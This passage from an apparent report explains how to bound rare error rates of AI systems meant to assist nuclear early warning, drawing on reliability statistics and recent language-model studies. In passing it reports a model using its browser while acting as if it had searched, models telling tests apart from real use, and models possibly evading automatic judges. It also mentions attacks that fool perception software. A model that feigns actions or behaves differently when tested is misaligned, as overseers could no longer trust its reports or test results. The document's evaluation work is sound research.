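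Zhang and colleagues also calculated that a pattern that hid a vehicle in 99 per cent of video frames would still let the software recognise it about once every 3.3 seconds, often enough to follow it. These occasional detections help the defender only when the attacker is trying to hide something. If an attacker could make the software detect a nonexistent missile in just 1 per cent of frames, the software would report one about every 3.3 seconds, unless it required the same detection in several frames. The RAND study tested only attempts to hide objects, so its reassuring results may not apply to false alarms.

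Cross-checks make both kinds of attack harder. An opponent who fools a camera may also have to fool a radar and a radio receiver, and make sure their readings agree. This protection is weaker if the sensors feed into the same software, since an intruder could change all the readings there.

*Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) points out that, for an intruder who already has access to the computers, an ordinary cyberattack on the AI part of a system is often more practical than the mathematical attacks that researchers study. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023) calls strong cyber defence the first protection against many, and probably most, attacks on AI. It also advises the US Air Force to attack the AI components during testing. The Go experiments suggest that testers should develop new attacks for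 each version of a system, because a version that resists all the old attacks may still fail against a new one. Even if the testers' attacks fail, a more skilled opponent might still succeed.

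## How much testing is needed to bound a rare error rate

A system with a perfect test record may make errors too rare for the test to catch, even when nobody is trying to deceive it. The number of trials determines the upper bound on the error rate, which is often much higher than people expect.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system goes through n independent trials, each with a probability p of an error. The chance of no errors is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−np) when p is small. If the system makes no errors, the 95 per cent upper bound on p is the value at which an error-free run would occur only one time in 20. At that value e^(−np) = 0.05, so np is the natural logarithm of 20, or about 3. The bound is therefore about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

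A system that has handled 100 crises without an error could still have an error rate of 3 per cent. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is no higher than one in a million, testers would need about three million trials without an error. For 99 per cent confidence, they would need about 4.6 million. If one error occurred during the test, they would need about 4.7 million trials for 95 per cent confidence.

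The bound is an upper limit on the error rate, not an estimate of it. A system that has handled 100 crises without an error may have an error rate of one in a billion, but 100 crises are too few to rule out a rate of 2 per cent.

The imaginary early-warning system observes 10,000 harmless events a year, so it would take 300 years to observe three million. Engineers could instead replay three million recorded events in 35 days, at one a second. Finding that many realistic events with known answers would be harder.

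### What counts as a trial

*Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) sets strict conditions for this kind of calculation. Testers must detect every failure, and future use must have exactly the same mix of inputs as the test. The paper gives the example of software that stops doing its normal job when a particular combination of inputs switches it into maintenance mode. The operating records contain no examples of that combination, because the developers don't regard maintenance as normal use. If a new owner's equipment occasionally sends it, the software will fail repeatedly despite its clean record.

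Hidden dependencies can also spoil a test. In another of their examples, a developer assured assessors that some software did not depend on GPS signals. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the software soon stopped working properly.

Three million error-free trials in peacetime support a bound of one error in a million trials only for peacetime. Trials from the same crisis also may not be independent. If a system makes 100 assessments during one standoff and all of them rest on the same view of the opponent's intentions, they are closer to one trial than to 100.

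### Targets in industry and aviation

IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, has four safety integrity levels, with separate targets for systems that act only on demand, such as an emergency shutdown, and systems that work continuously. The table lists the targets as Ladkin and Littlewood report them, along with the failure-free record needed for 95 per cent confidence that a system meets each one.

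| Level | Failures per demand | Clean demands needed | Failures per hour | Clean hours needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | below 1 in 10 | 30 | below 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |
| 2 | below 1 in 100 | 300 | below 1 in 1 million | 3 million |
| 3 | below 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | below 1 in 10 million | 30 million |
| 4 | below 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | below 1 in 100 million | 300 million |

An early-warning system needs both kinds of target: an hourly rate for false alarms, which could happen at any time, and a failure rate per demand for detecting attacks. One false alarm a century is about 1.1 per million hours, just above the hourly limit for level 2. Missing 1 per cent of attacks is one failure in 100 demands, on the border between levels 1 and 2. Officers can count false alarms in ordinary operation, but for missed attacks they have to rely on substitutes such as missile tests.

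Aviation's best-known reliability target requires civil airliners to have fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation, according to *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993). A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that only just met this target would still have about a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. Each aircraft also has many critical systems, which adds to the risk.

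The figure excludes software faults. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood, 2000) quotes aviation guidance that sets no numerical target for software errors, on the grounds that no available method of estimating them gives enough confidence. The guidance relies on good development practices instead. Littlewood agrees that these are necessary but finds no evidence that they are sufficient. IEC 61508 also lets developers follow recommended methods without demonstrating that their software meets the number.

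### Why testing runs out

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, explain why testing cannot establish that software has an extremely low failure rate, even if it does. Suppose a system should have a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, or about one failure in ten billion hours. The first failure would take 1.14 million years on average to appear when testing one copy, and 114 years when testing 10,000 copies at once.

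Developers can extrapolate from their progress in fixing bugs, but reaching the target can still take impractically long. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli discuss, a program failed on 98 per cent of inputs after the first fix and on less than 0.1 per cent after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years.

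Reliability improves more slowly as testing continues because the bugs that cause the most failures tend to appear first. In Littlewood's data on a command and control system, total testing time rose almost twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, while the average time between failures rose less than fourfold. On some large IBM systems, about a third of the faults would each cause a failure only once in about 5,000 years. A system with 1,000 such faults would still fail about once every five years.

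A fix can also introduce a new fault. Littlewood's cautious solution is to treat the corrected program as a new one and count only the error-free trials since the last fix. This would be especially demanding for learned systems, since retraining a model to correct one error can change its answers to other inputs. A military that replaced its model every six months would have to start the three million trials again each time.

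Butler and Finelli's argument is weaker for systems that make few decisions. If a program receives one input a month and testers can run each input in a tenth of a second, testing would take an average of 16 days to reveal a failure rate of one in a billion per ten hours of operation. Software that advises commanders may be closer to this program than to a flight controller. But testers must also check whether each answer is right, which Butler and Finelli warn often takes much longer than running the test, and in a crisis there may be nobody who knows the right answer.

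### Predicting the future from a clean record

A commander may care less about an upper bound on the failure rate than about the chance that the system will get through the next crisis without failing. Bayesian statistics can estimate that chance, but the assessor has to start with a prior, which assigns a weight to each possible failure rate before the test.

If an assessor starts by giving every failure rate equal weight, then after t₀ hours without a failure, the weight on a rate λ is proportional to e^(−λt₀), the chance that a system with that rate would have survived that long. The average chance of surviving another t hours, using these weights, is t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t). When t equals t₀, this is one half, so a system that has run for a given time without failing has only an even chance of running that long again. Littlewood and Strigini are best known for this result.

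An early-warning system with ten years free of false alarms would therefore have a 50 per cent chance of another ten. It would need 990 years without a false alarm to have a 99 per cent chance of another ten. Under the equivalent formula for separate trials, a system that has handled 100 crises without an error has a 99 per cent chance of handling the next one correctly, but only a 50 per cent chance of handling the next 100 without an error.

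### What earlier evidence can add

Assessors usually have some idea of how reliable a system is before they test it. They may know how its predecessors performed, how carefully its developers worked, or that a mathematical proof covers part of it. Suppose they judge this evidence to be equivalent to 1,000 crises without an error. After 100 real crises without an error, counting the earlier evidence raises the chance that the next 100 will also be error-free from 50 to 92 per cent, and lowers the upper bound on the error rate from about 3 to 0.3 per cent. This improvement depends on the assessors' judgement, and 1,000 may be far too generous if the earlier evidence came from peacetime exercises.

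Engineers do make such judgements. Littlewood describes the software that shuts down the reactor at Britain's Sizewell B nuclear power station, which was originally required to fail no more than once in 10,000 demands. After extensive testing and analysis, experts agreed that the evidence supported a limit of only one in 1,000. A review of the whole plant's safety found this was good enough. The safety records of recent civil aircraft support engineers' earlier claims about them, but equally competent engineers were wrong about the Ariane 5 rocket.

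*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) presents HIP-LLM, a method that makes the role of judgement explicit. HIP-LLM calculates the chance that a model will complete a given number of future tasks without a failure. It sorts tasks into domains, such as law and coding, and divides these into subdomains, such as different programming languages. Results in one subdomain affect the estimates for others in the same domain, but not those in other domains. The method then weights each kind of task by how often users are likely to need it.

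The assessor enters a range of priors instead of one, and the method returns a range of answers. In the crisis example, one assessor might give the earlier evidence no weight while another treats it as 1,000 clean crises. A simplified version of the method would then put the chance of 100 more clean crises between 50 and 92 per cent. A commander could see from that range how much the answer depends on opinions about the earlier evidence.

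HIP-LLM assumes that tasks are independent and come from a known mix, and that the model starts each one in a fresh session. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues therefore exclude long-running conversations and agents whose later tasks depend on earlier ones. A model that followed a crisis for a week would break the independence assumption, because an early mistake about why an army was moving could affect every later assessment. The method also treats each task as a success or a failure, so it does not measure how severe a failure is.

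### When backup systems fail together

Testers can also get around the limits of testing by combining several systems. Suppose three programs vote, and each is wrong on one input in a million. The majority can be wrong only if at least two programs fail on the same input. If failures are independent, the chance of this is about 3p², where p is each program's error rate, or three in a trillion. No test could confirm that rate directly, but testers could support it with a few million trials of each program if they knew the failures were independent.

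Systems built by separate teams can still fail on the same cases, because some cases are harder than others. Suppose 1 per cent of cases are hard, and two systems each fail, independently, on 10 per cent of the hard cases and on none of the easy ones. Each system fails on one case in 1,000, so multiplying the two rates would predict that both fail on one case in a million. The actual rate is one in 10,000, a hundred times as high.

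*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently, using a problem similar to early warning. Working separately, 27 students at two universities wrote programs that used radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each program had to pass 200 tests before the researchers ran it on a million more. Six programs never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right more than 99.9 per cent of the time.

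In Knight and Leveson's experiment, at least two programs failed on the same test 1,255 times. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates that there would have been about 127 such cases if the programs had failed independently. On two tests, eight programs failed together. Some of the students who wrote the programs had made the same geometry mistakes, such as forgetting that three points on a straight line can form an angle of either 0 or 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson cautioned that their result came from one small problem, and that combining programs might still be useful.

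*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents instead of students. The agents used models from several companies and wrote in three programming languages. Of their 69 programs, 48 passed the first 200 tests. In the next million tests, two or more programs failed on the same test 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. Many had drawn the wrong kind of circle around three points, and using a different company's model or a different language did not prevent this error.

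Voting still made the programs about three times as reliable: a single program failed 387 times on average, while a group of three failed 131 times. If failures had been independent, the group would have averaged about 0.3 failures. An engineer who multiplied the failure rates would therefore have underestimated the group's risk of failure more than 400-fold.

Independence is also very hard to establish when failures are rare. In an example from Butler and Finelli, each program fails once in 100,000 hours, so independence implies a joint failure about once in ten billion hours. If joint failures instead happened once in ten million hours, a tester who ran the programs for 100 years would have about a 92 per cent chance of never seeing one.

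Littlewood suggests a more promising approach, which is to back up a complex main system with a simple one. Sizewell's main protection system had 100,000 lines of code, and its backup was a much simpler hard-wired circuit. Engineers may be able to prove that a simple device has no design faults. If they think there is a one-in-100 chance that the proof is wrong, and the main system fails on one demand in 10,000, the combined failure rate is at most one in a million. This calculation still assumes that the backup's correctness is independent of when the main system fails, but that is easier to believe than that two complex programs fail independently. It is less clear what the equivalent backup would be for an AI system that judges an enemy's intentions, since nobody can write a simple rule for that and prove it right.

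### How often language models share mistakes

A headquarters might ask several companies' language models the same question and trust the majority answer. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. More accurate models shared more of their wrong answers, even when they came from different companies. Some of this agreement may be due to faulty answer keys, since two good models will often agree when the key is wrong.

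When models share mistakes, a vote among them can be less accurate than the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, against 90.5 per cent for the best single model. For 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the vote often failed to select it.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how many independent votes a panel of k models is equivalent to, using the formula k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)φ), where φ is the average correlation between the models' errors. Nine models with a correlation of 0.39 were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes, and adding more models with the same correlation could never raise this above 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent.

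Agreement between the models was still evidence that an answer was right. The panel was right on 72 per cent of all questions and on 91 per cent of those where all nine models gave the same answer. An officer would be right to trust a unanimous panel more, but not to treat its answer as near certain. Many of the questions were deliberately ambiguous, and the majority view of 100 people counted as the right answer, so clearer questions might produce fewer shared errors.

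Correlations between pairs of models can also understate how often all of them fail. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models on competition mathematics. All 67 were wrong on 17 of 330 problems, or 5.2 per cent, about 2.5 times as often as the pairwise correlations implied. No method of choosing among the models' answers can help when all of them are wrong. The exact ratio is uncertain because the count is small and the grading was automatic.

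Forecasting is closer to the work of an intelligence analyst. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. For human forecasters, the correlation is usually between 0.1 and 0.3. These models are older, but the gap is large enough that a second opinion from a human could be more useful than one from another model, even if the human is somewhat less accurate. A radar reading could be more useful still, because it adds evidence that neither model had.

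### What Waymo's mileage can resolve

Driverless cars are the strongest evidence that people can count and reduce a learned system's severe errors. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reports the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, in which Waymo's cars were involved in 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

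Injury crashes are common enough to make this a precise comparison. If human drivers would have had 800 of them over the same distance, a reduction of 82 per cent would leave 144. Chance could easily shift that count by 24 in either direction, so the true reduction would probably lie between 79 and 85 per cent, assuming the human figure is accurate. Since an injury crash is a severe error by most standards, this is good evidence for the optimists' view.

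The same mileage provides much weaker evidence about deaths. Suppose human drivers have one fatal crash per 100 million miles, which is roughly the American rate. They would average 2.7 fatal crashes over 270 million miles. A driverless fleet with the same rate would have a 7 per cent chance of having none over that distance. By the rule of three, a fleet would need to drive 300 million miles without a fatal crash to show with 95 per cent confidence that its rate was lower. The fall in injury crashes makes a fall in deaths likely, but the two need not fall by the same proportion.

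A large total can also hide a problem in one kind of place. On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several had entered a construction closure. One tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year, but kept its cars running on city streets. The company said there were no injuries or collisions. The freeway problem is compatible with the low injury rate, because a car can drive very safely on ordinary roads and still misread a rare closure. Several cars made the same mistake, as one would expect from a fleet that shares its software.

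The suspensions also support the case for optimism, because the errors were visible, the regulator could act within days, and Waymo could keep collecting data elsewhere. Its cars give more than half a million rides a week. If the average ride is five miles, that is about 130 million miles a year. After a software update, Waymo could learn within a month or two whether injury crashes had become much more common. The 300 million miles needed for fatal crashes would take more than two years, and the software would probably have changed again by then.

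### Why crises offer no comparable exposure

Armed forces can count some errors in the same way. Missile-warning satellites observe so many harmless events that a decade without errors could usefully bound the rate of routine false alarms. But the errors most likely to start a war may occur only when two states are close to fighting. The imaginary system that handles 100 crisis cases a year could go a year without a severe error even if its true average were three a year. Those 100 cases might also come from only two or three separate crises, which would weaken the bound further.

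Road crashes are also easy to count. Police and insurers record injuries, and researchers can compare a fleet's record with that of human drivers on the same streets. After a crisis, historians may argue for decades about whether a warning was correct or a threat was necessary. Governments keep many near misses secret, and both sides may have changed their weapons and plans before the next crisis. Engineers can also correct a fleet's software after a crash and keep the fleet running, while a nuclear war might leave nobody able to correct the software.

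The same arithmetic applies to people. No officer has handled three million crises, or even 100, so nobody can show that human judgement meets a target of one error in a million either. It would be unfair to reject an AI system only because it cannot meet a standard of proof that the officers it assists have never met. However, officers differ from one another, so when one makes an unusual mistake, the others need not make it too. If every command post uses the same model, a rare error could appear in all of them on the same day.

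## Estimating rare failures with fewer tests

Nobody can run three million realistic crises, but testers don't have to choose their cases at random. Structural engineers have long estimated failure rates too small to observe directly, and researchers have recently adapted their methods, along with a few others, to language models. These methods can cut the number of tests tenfold, a hundredfold or more. Like random testing, though, they need a description of the cases the system will face and a way to tell which answers are wrong, and both are hard to get for a crisis.

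### Testing where failures are common

In importance sampling, testers draw cases from a source that produces more failures than real use does, then weight each failure to correct for the difference. Suppose a warning system misreads one research rocket in ten and makes no other errors, and one track in 1,000 is a research rocket. Its error rate is then one in 10,000. A random test of 1,000 tracks would have a 90 per cent chance of finding no errors. Testers could instead use 500 rockets and 500 other tracks.

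| | Rockets | Other tracks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of tracks in use | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| Share of tracks in the test | 50% | 50% |
| Weight of each error | 0.002 | about 2 |
| Errors expected in 1,000 tests | 50 | 0 |

Each weight is the share in use divided by the share in the test. The weights of the 50 errors add up to 0.1, and dividing that sum by the 1,000 tests gives the correct rate of one in 10,000. Chance would typically shift this estimate by about 14 per cent. A random test would need about 530,000 tracks to be as precise.

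The general formula for k tests is:

Estimated failure rate = (1 ÷ k) × the sum of h(x) × p(x) ÷ q(x) over all tests

Here p(x) is the probability of case x in use, q(x) is its probability in the test, and h(x) is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. With this method, Kim and colleagues needed up to 156 times fewer runs to measure failures that clustered on a few inputs.

Angell and colleagues applied the same idea to the many answers a model might give to one request. They first put 313 harmful requests to five small open models. With randomness switched off, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6 per cent of the requests. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74 per cent of the requests produced at least one harmful answer.

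To reduce the number of answers they had to sample, the researchers altered the model's internal activity so that it refused less often. They sampled from this altered model and weighted each harmful answer by the probability that the original model would write it, divided by the probability that the altered model would. With 500 samples, they could estimate rates of around one in 10,000.

The researchers then had another AI model reword each request 25 times without changing its meaning. Some rewordings changed the estimated rate of harmful answers by several orders of magnitude. For one request to the model Phi-4, the estimate was about one in a million for the original wording and 19 per cent for the worst rewording. The 19 per cent figure is easy to confirm by repeating the request, and the rewordings with the highest estimates did produce harmful answers sooner. The one-in-a-million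 figure is much less certain, because the researchers checked their estimates against only 10,000 ordinary answers per request. Still, a safety test that uses one wording of a request could badly underestimate the risk from another.

The method requires access to the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so an army that rents a commercial model would need the developer's help.

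The method's main weakness is that it can miss a whole type of failure. Suppose the warning system also misreads every balloon of one rare type, which makes up one track in 5,000. The true error rate is now three in 10,000. But there is a 90 per cent chance that none of the 500 other tracks in the test is a balloon of this type. In that case, the testers would still expect to estimate one in 10,000, give or take 14 per cent. If one such balloon did appear, its large weight would push the estimate up to about 21 in 10,000. The method is right on average, but testers who use it once will probably get an answer that is far too low and have no sign that it is wrong.

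In *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation*, Arief, Huang and colleagues (2020) showed that importance sampling can underestimate how often a system fails. They tested a simple version of the method on an artificial system that could fail in two ways. It found only one of them, and its estimate was about 50 per cent too low, although the calculated error was usually under 5 per cent. They instead estimate an upper bound on the failure rate, using a neural network to mark out every region where failure is still possible. In a simulation of one car following another, 1,000 runs were enough to check whether the crash rate was below one in 100 million. They put the time at about 400 seconds, compared with 3.7 months for random testing.

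The guarantee behind this bound assumes that any case more extreme than a failure is also a failure. That is roughly true of a car that has to stop behind another, since harder braking by the car in front makes a crash more likely. It is much less plausible for a system that interprets threats, because a language model might misread a vague threat but understand a blunt one.

### Reaching a rare failure in steps

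Testers can also approach a rare failure through a series of milder ones, a method that engineers call subset simulation. If F₁, F₂ and so on are increasingly severe events, each of which includes the next, the probability of the worst event F is:

P(F) = P(F₁) × P(F₂ given F₁) × … × P(F given the event before it)

A probability of one in 1,000 can be written as the product of three probabilities of one in ten, and measuring those three takes far fewer tests than measuring one in 1,000 directly. *Subset Simulation Method for Rare Event Estimation* (2015) includes simulations in which subset simulation drastically outperforms random sampling for rare events.

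Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, used this method to study extremely long and repetitive answers, which mostly waste computing power but are easy to measure. In one experiment, they sent 1,000 prompts to Claude Sonnet 4.6 and found that a tenth of the answers were at least 878 tokens (words or parts of words) long. They made small changes to the prompts behind those answers and rejected any change that brought the answer back below 878 tokens, until they had 1,000 prompts again. A tenth of the new answers reached 1,719 tokens. In the next round, the top tenth reached 8,118. In the last round, about 335 of the 1,000 answers reached the target of 20,000 tokens.

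The estimated probability is therefore 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, or about one in 3,000. The procedure took 3,700 queries, because each round reused 100 prompts from the one before. At that probability, 3,700 random prompts would have produced only one or two answers of that length. The method needs only the prompts and the answers, so it also works on models that users can reach only through a company's servers.

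However, each prompt was a string of 40 word fragments that the researchers selected at random with the help of a small language model, and using a different small model could change the results greatly. The estimated chance of an overlong answer from Nvidia's Nemotron Nano 9B was 55 per cent with one source of prompts and 0.9 per cent with another. Eshra and colleagues therefore call their figures "controlled reference measures" and warn against reading them as rates in actual use.

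Such figures can still help to compare models. When the researchers tested two newer models with two sources of prompts, the rates changed but the models' order stayed the same for both behaviours. But comparisons require care. GPT-5.4 was about 39 times as likely as Claude Sonnet 4.6 to reach 20,000 tokens, but the two had different reasoning settings, and a safety filter had blocked 73 per cent of the original prompts to Claude.

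The method can fail when the mild events do not lead to the severe one. In *The Geometry of Limit State Function Graphs and Subset Simulation*, Breitung (2017) built a system with two parts, either of which can make it fail. One part shows signs of strain early but rarely fails. The other shows little strain until it is close to failing, and is about 110 times as likely to fail. The early signs led the simulation away from the likelier failure. In the artificial example by Arief and colleagues, a version of the stepwise method gave estimates 30 to 40 per cent too low.

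The method suits answer length because an answer can get longer by degrees, but a system may misread an opponent all at once. If it correctly identifies a military exercise until one detail makes it report an attack, there may be no partly wrong answers to guide the search. Testers could use the system's stated probability of an attack to measure severity, but this would help only if the probability rose gradually before the wrong answer.

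### Extrapolating from the worst cases

A developer who has tested 1,000 prompts may want to know about the worst of the next 100,000. One way to extrapolate is to use extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and similar events.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimated the chance of a harmful answer for each prompt in a test, even if no harmful answer had appeared. They then looked at how this chance rises among the worst prompts. If Q(n) is the level that only one prompt in n reaches, their model is:

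−ln Q(n) = C × n^(−b)

The constants C and b come from taking logarithms and fitting a straight line to the ten worst prompts in the test. Suppose the worst 1 per cent of prompts have at least a one-in-10,000 chance of a harmful answer, and the worst 0.1 per cent have at least a one-in-1,000 chance. Then −ln Q falls by a quarter, from 9.2 to 6.9, as n grows tenfold. If it falls by another quarter with each further tenfold increase, it will be about 3.9 for the worst prompt in 100,000, which means a 2 per cent chance of a harmful answer.

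The researchers tested this on Claude models from 2024, with prompts that asked for dangerous chemical and biological information. They used between 100 and 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time, and 86 per cent of the time when they used 900 prompts to forecast for 90,000.

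The estimates were too low 34 per cent of the time. Jones and colleagues consider underestimates the more dangerous error because they give developers false confidence. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the prompts, gave estimates that were too low 72 per cent of the time. The average error, measured on a logarithmic scale, was a factor of about 50, so some of the misses must have been very large.

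Most of these tests measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes little computation. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled whole answers and checked them for a key word. They forecast whether any prompt would produce the word more than half the time, and were right in 75 per cent of cases.

The forecasts depend on the later prompts coming from the same source as the test prompts. The ten worst peacetime questions may show how a system will handle the worst of the next 100,000 peacetime questions, but they can't show how it will handle a question about an opponent putting nuclear forces on alert. Even when the prompts come from the same source, the straight line can give wrong forecasts if the rarest failures have a different cause from the ten in the test.

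### Replaying real use

A developer with records of real use can avoid inventing test cases altogether. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI does this. Researchers take a random sample of conversations with an existing model, after removing identifying information, and cut each one off after a message from the user. The new model writes the next reply, and another model checks it for misbehaviour. The forecast is simply:

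Forecast rate = number of bad replies ÷ number of replayed conversations

The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. The researchers forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in each of three new models, and most forecasts were within two to five times the true rate. For GPT-5.4, they finalized the forecasts before looking at the results.

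GPT-5.4 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for information. The replay gave a forecast of 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Most of the gap came from differences between the test software and the real product, which engineers can fix. Without these differences, the worst GPT-5.4 forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5.

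The replay forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. But they were closer than that assumption for eight of the 11 rates that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, which are the cases where a developer most needs a forecast.

Replay does not reduce the number of tests needed to find a rare failure. The researchers assumed that their audit would notice any new kind of misbehaviour that appeared at least ten times in a sample of about 700,000. To be nearly sure of ten appearances, they needed an expected count of about 20, which corresponds to a rate of one in 35,000, or about 0.003 per cent. The rule of three would give a lower limit of one in 233,000, but only if the audit noticed every case. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations would have about a 10 per cent chance of appearing in a replay of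 a million. Williams and colleagues suggest replaying more of the conversations that are likely to go wrong and correcting for the oversampling afterwards, a form of importance sampling.

### How to score an estimate

An estimate of a rare failure rate can have a tiny absolute error and still be useless. If the true rate is one in a million, an estimate of zero is off by only 0.0001 percentage points. Researchers therefore usually score the ratio between the estimate and the true rate. Williams and colleagues treat an estimate five times too high and one five times too low as equally bad. To avoid dividing by zero, they add half a failure to the count, so zero failures in 700,000 conversations gives a rate of about one in 1.4 million.

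But underestimating a failure rate is worse than overestimating it, because a developer may then release a dangerous system rather than hold back a safe one. The Itakura–Saito loss, another common score, penalizes underestimates more heavily. For a true rate q and an estimate p, it equals q ÷ p − ln(q ÷ p) − 1, so an estimate ten times too low scores 6.7 and one ten times too high scores 1.4.

The choice of score can determine which method looks best. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) compared four methods on very small language models. Each method estimated how often a random input would lead to a particular next word, for words with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. The true rates came from earlier work by other researchers, who ran the models on about 4.3 billion random inputs per source.

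Two importance-sampling methods often found no inputs that led to the rarest words, so their estimates were zero. A new stepwise method usually did best on scores that treated overestimates and underestimates about equally, but it did worse than an older method that tended to overestimate when scores penalized underestimates heavily. Parulekar and Liu propose a score that stays finite when the estimate is zero and lets the user set how much more heavily it penalizes underestimates than overestimates.

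A military deciding whether a warning system may trigger an alert should probably prefer a method that tends to overestimate the system's error rate. The same preference could do harm when the military compares the system with the officers who do the job now. If testers overestimate the software's error rate but use an ordinary average for the officers, they may reject the software even when it is safer.

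### Which cases a crisis would bring

All four methods estimate a failure rate for a particular mix of cases. Aviation engineers can often describe that mix. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) covers systems such as automatic landing, which testers can run on inputs drawn from a model of the conditions an aircraft will meet. Engineers can base such a model on records of many ordinary landings, but there is no comparable record of nuclear crises.

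Even ordinary use can change quickly. The rates that OpenAI's researchers measured typically varied more from week to week within a single release than from one model to the next, although changes to the models' instructions may explain some of this.

If testers know the error rate for each kind of case, they can recalculate the overall rate for a different mix of cases without running new tests. For example, if rockets made up 5 per cent of tracks in a crisis instead of 0.1 per cent, the system that misreads one rocket in ten would have an error rate of one in 200, or 50 times as high as before. This works only for the kinds of cases they tested, and only if the system does no worse on them in a crisis.

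Wargames could supply missing cases. Experienced players could produce messages, troop movements and misunderstandings that no peacetime record contains, and testers could give the same game to several systems. But how often an event occurs in the games depends on the choices of their designers and players, so a surprise attack in a third of the games would not mean that a third of real crises would include one.

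A model may also notice that it is in a game. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to tell real use from tests, it labelled as tests at least 98.9 per cent of the records from conventional tests, but only 5.4 per cent of real conversations and a similar share of replayed ones. Models in earlier simulated crises may have launched nuclear weapons partly because they thought the situation was fictional.

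Better simulation might help. Williams and colleagues also replayed coding sessions by OpenAI staff, with one model imitating the software tools another was using. When the imitating model could consult the original session, the code, and past tool results, a third model could no longer distinguish real sessions from simulated ones. Militaries have similar records of what their own sensors and messages look like, but they have none of how an opponent would have responded to a move nobody made, and those responses may matter most in a crisis.

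Archives contain real warnings, including some that nearly had serious consequences. Testers could feed a system the data from a past false alarm in the order it arrived and see what the system would have reported at each minute. Even old or unrepresentative data can be useful. When OpenAI's researchers replayed public conversations from 2023 and 2024 instead of their own recent ones, the average error of their forecasts rose only from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. Old warnings may be less useful than old conversations, because people used chatbots in 2023 for much the same things as in 2026, whereas the next nuclear crisis may involve different countries and weapons from those of 1983.

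Nuclear archives also contain many false alarms but no warnings of a real nuclear missile attack. Testers could therefore use them to estimate how often a system raises false alarms, but not how often it would miss an attack. Governments have released only some of the cases. A language model's training data probably includes the famous ones, so the model may recognise the alarm of September 1983 as a known false alarm. To prevent this, testers would have to change the names, dates and numbers, or use records that are still secret.

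Where records are missing, experts could estimate how common each kind of case would be. They would disagree, so testers should calculate a failure rate for each expert's estimate and report the range. Suppose a system misreads 10 per cent of defensive movements but makes no other errors, and experts estimate that these movements would make up 1 to 20 per cent of cases in a crisis. The system's overall error rate would be between 0.1 and 2 per cent. That range is too wide to show that the system is safe, but it may be enough to justify rejecting the system.

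If one system makes fewer errors than another on every kind of case, and its errors are no more severe, it is safer whatever the mix of cases, so the experts do not have to agree on the mix. However, the comparison covers only the kinds of cases that someone thought to include.

### Who decides what counts as an error

A method that uses thousands of answers needs an automatic judge, usually another language model. When failures are rare, even a good judge can make the estimate badly wrong. Suppose one answer in 100,000 is harmful, and the judge catches every harmful answer but also flags one in every 1,000 harmless answers. In 100,000 answers, it will flag about 101, only one of which is harmful. Testers who counted every flag as a failure would overestimate the failure rate about a hundredfold.

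They could correct this by having people read the 101 flagged answers, which would take a few hours. Harmful answers that the judge misses are a bigger problem, because finding them would mean reading the other 99,899. Angell and colleagues warn that a sufficiently capable model might behave harmfully in ways a judge does not detect. Some of OpenAI's checks also depend on the model's written reasoning revealing what it intends. Williams and colleagues say this mostly works today but may not with future models.

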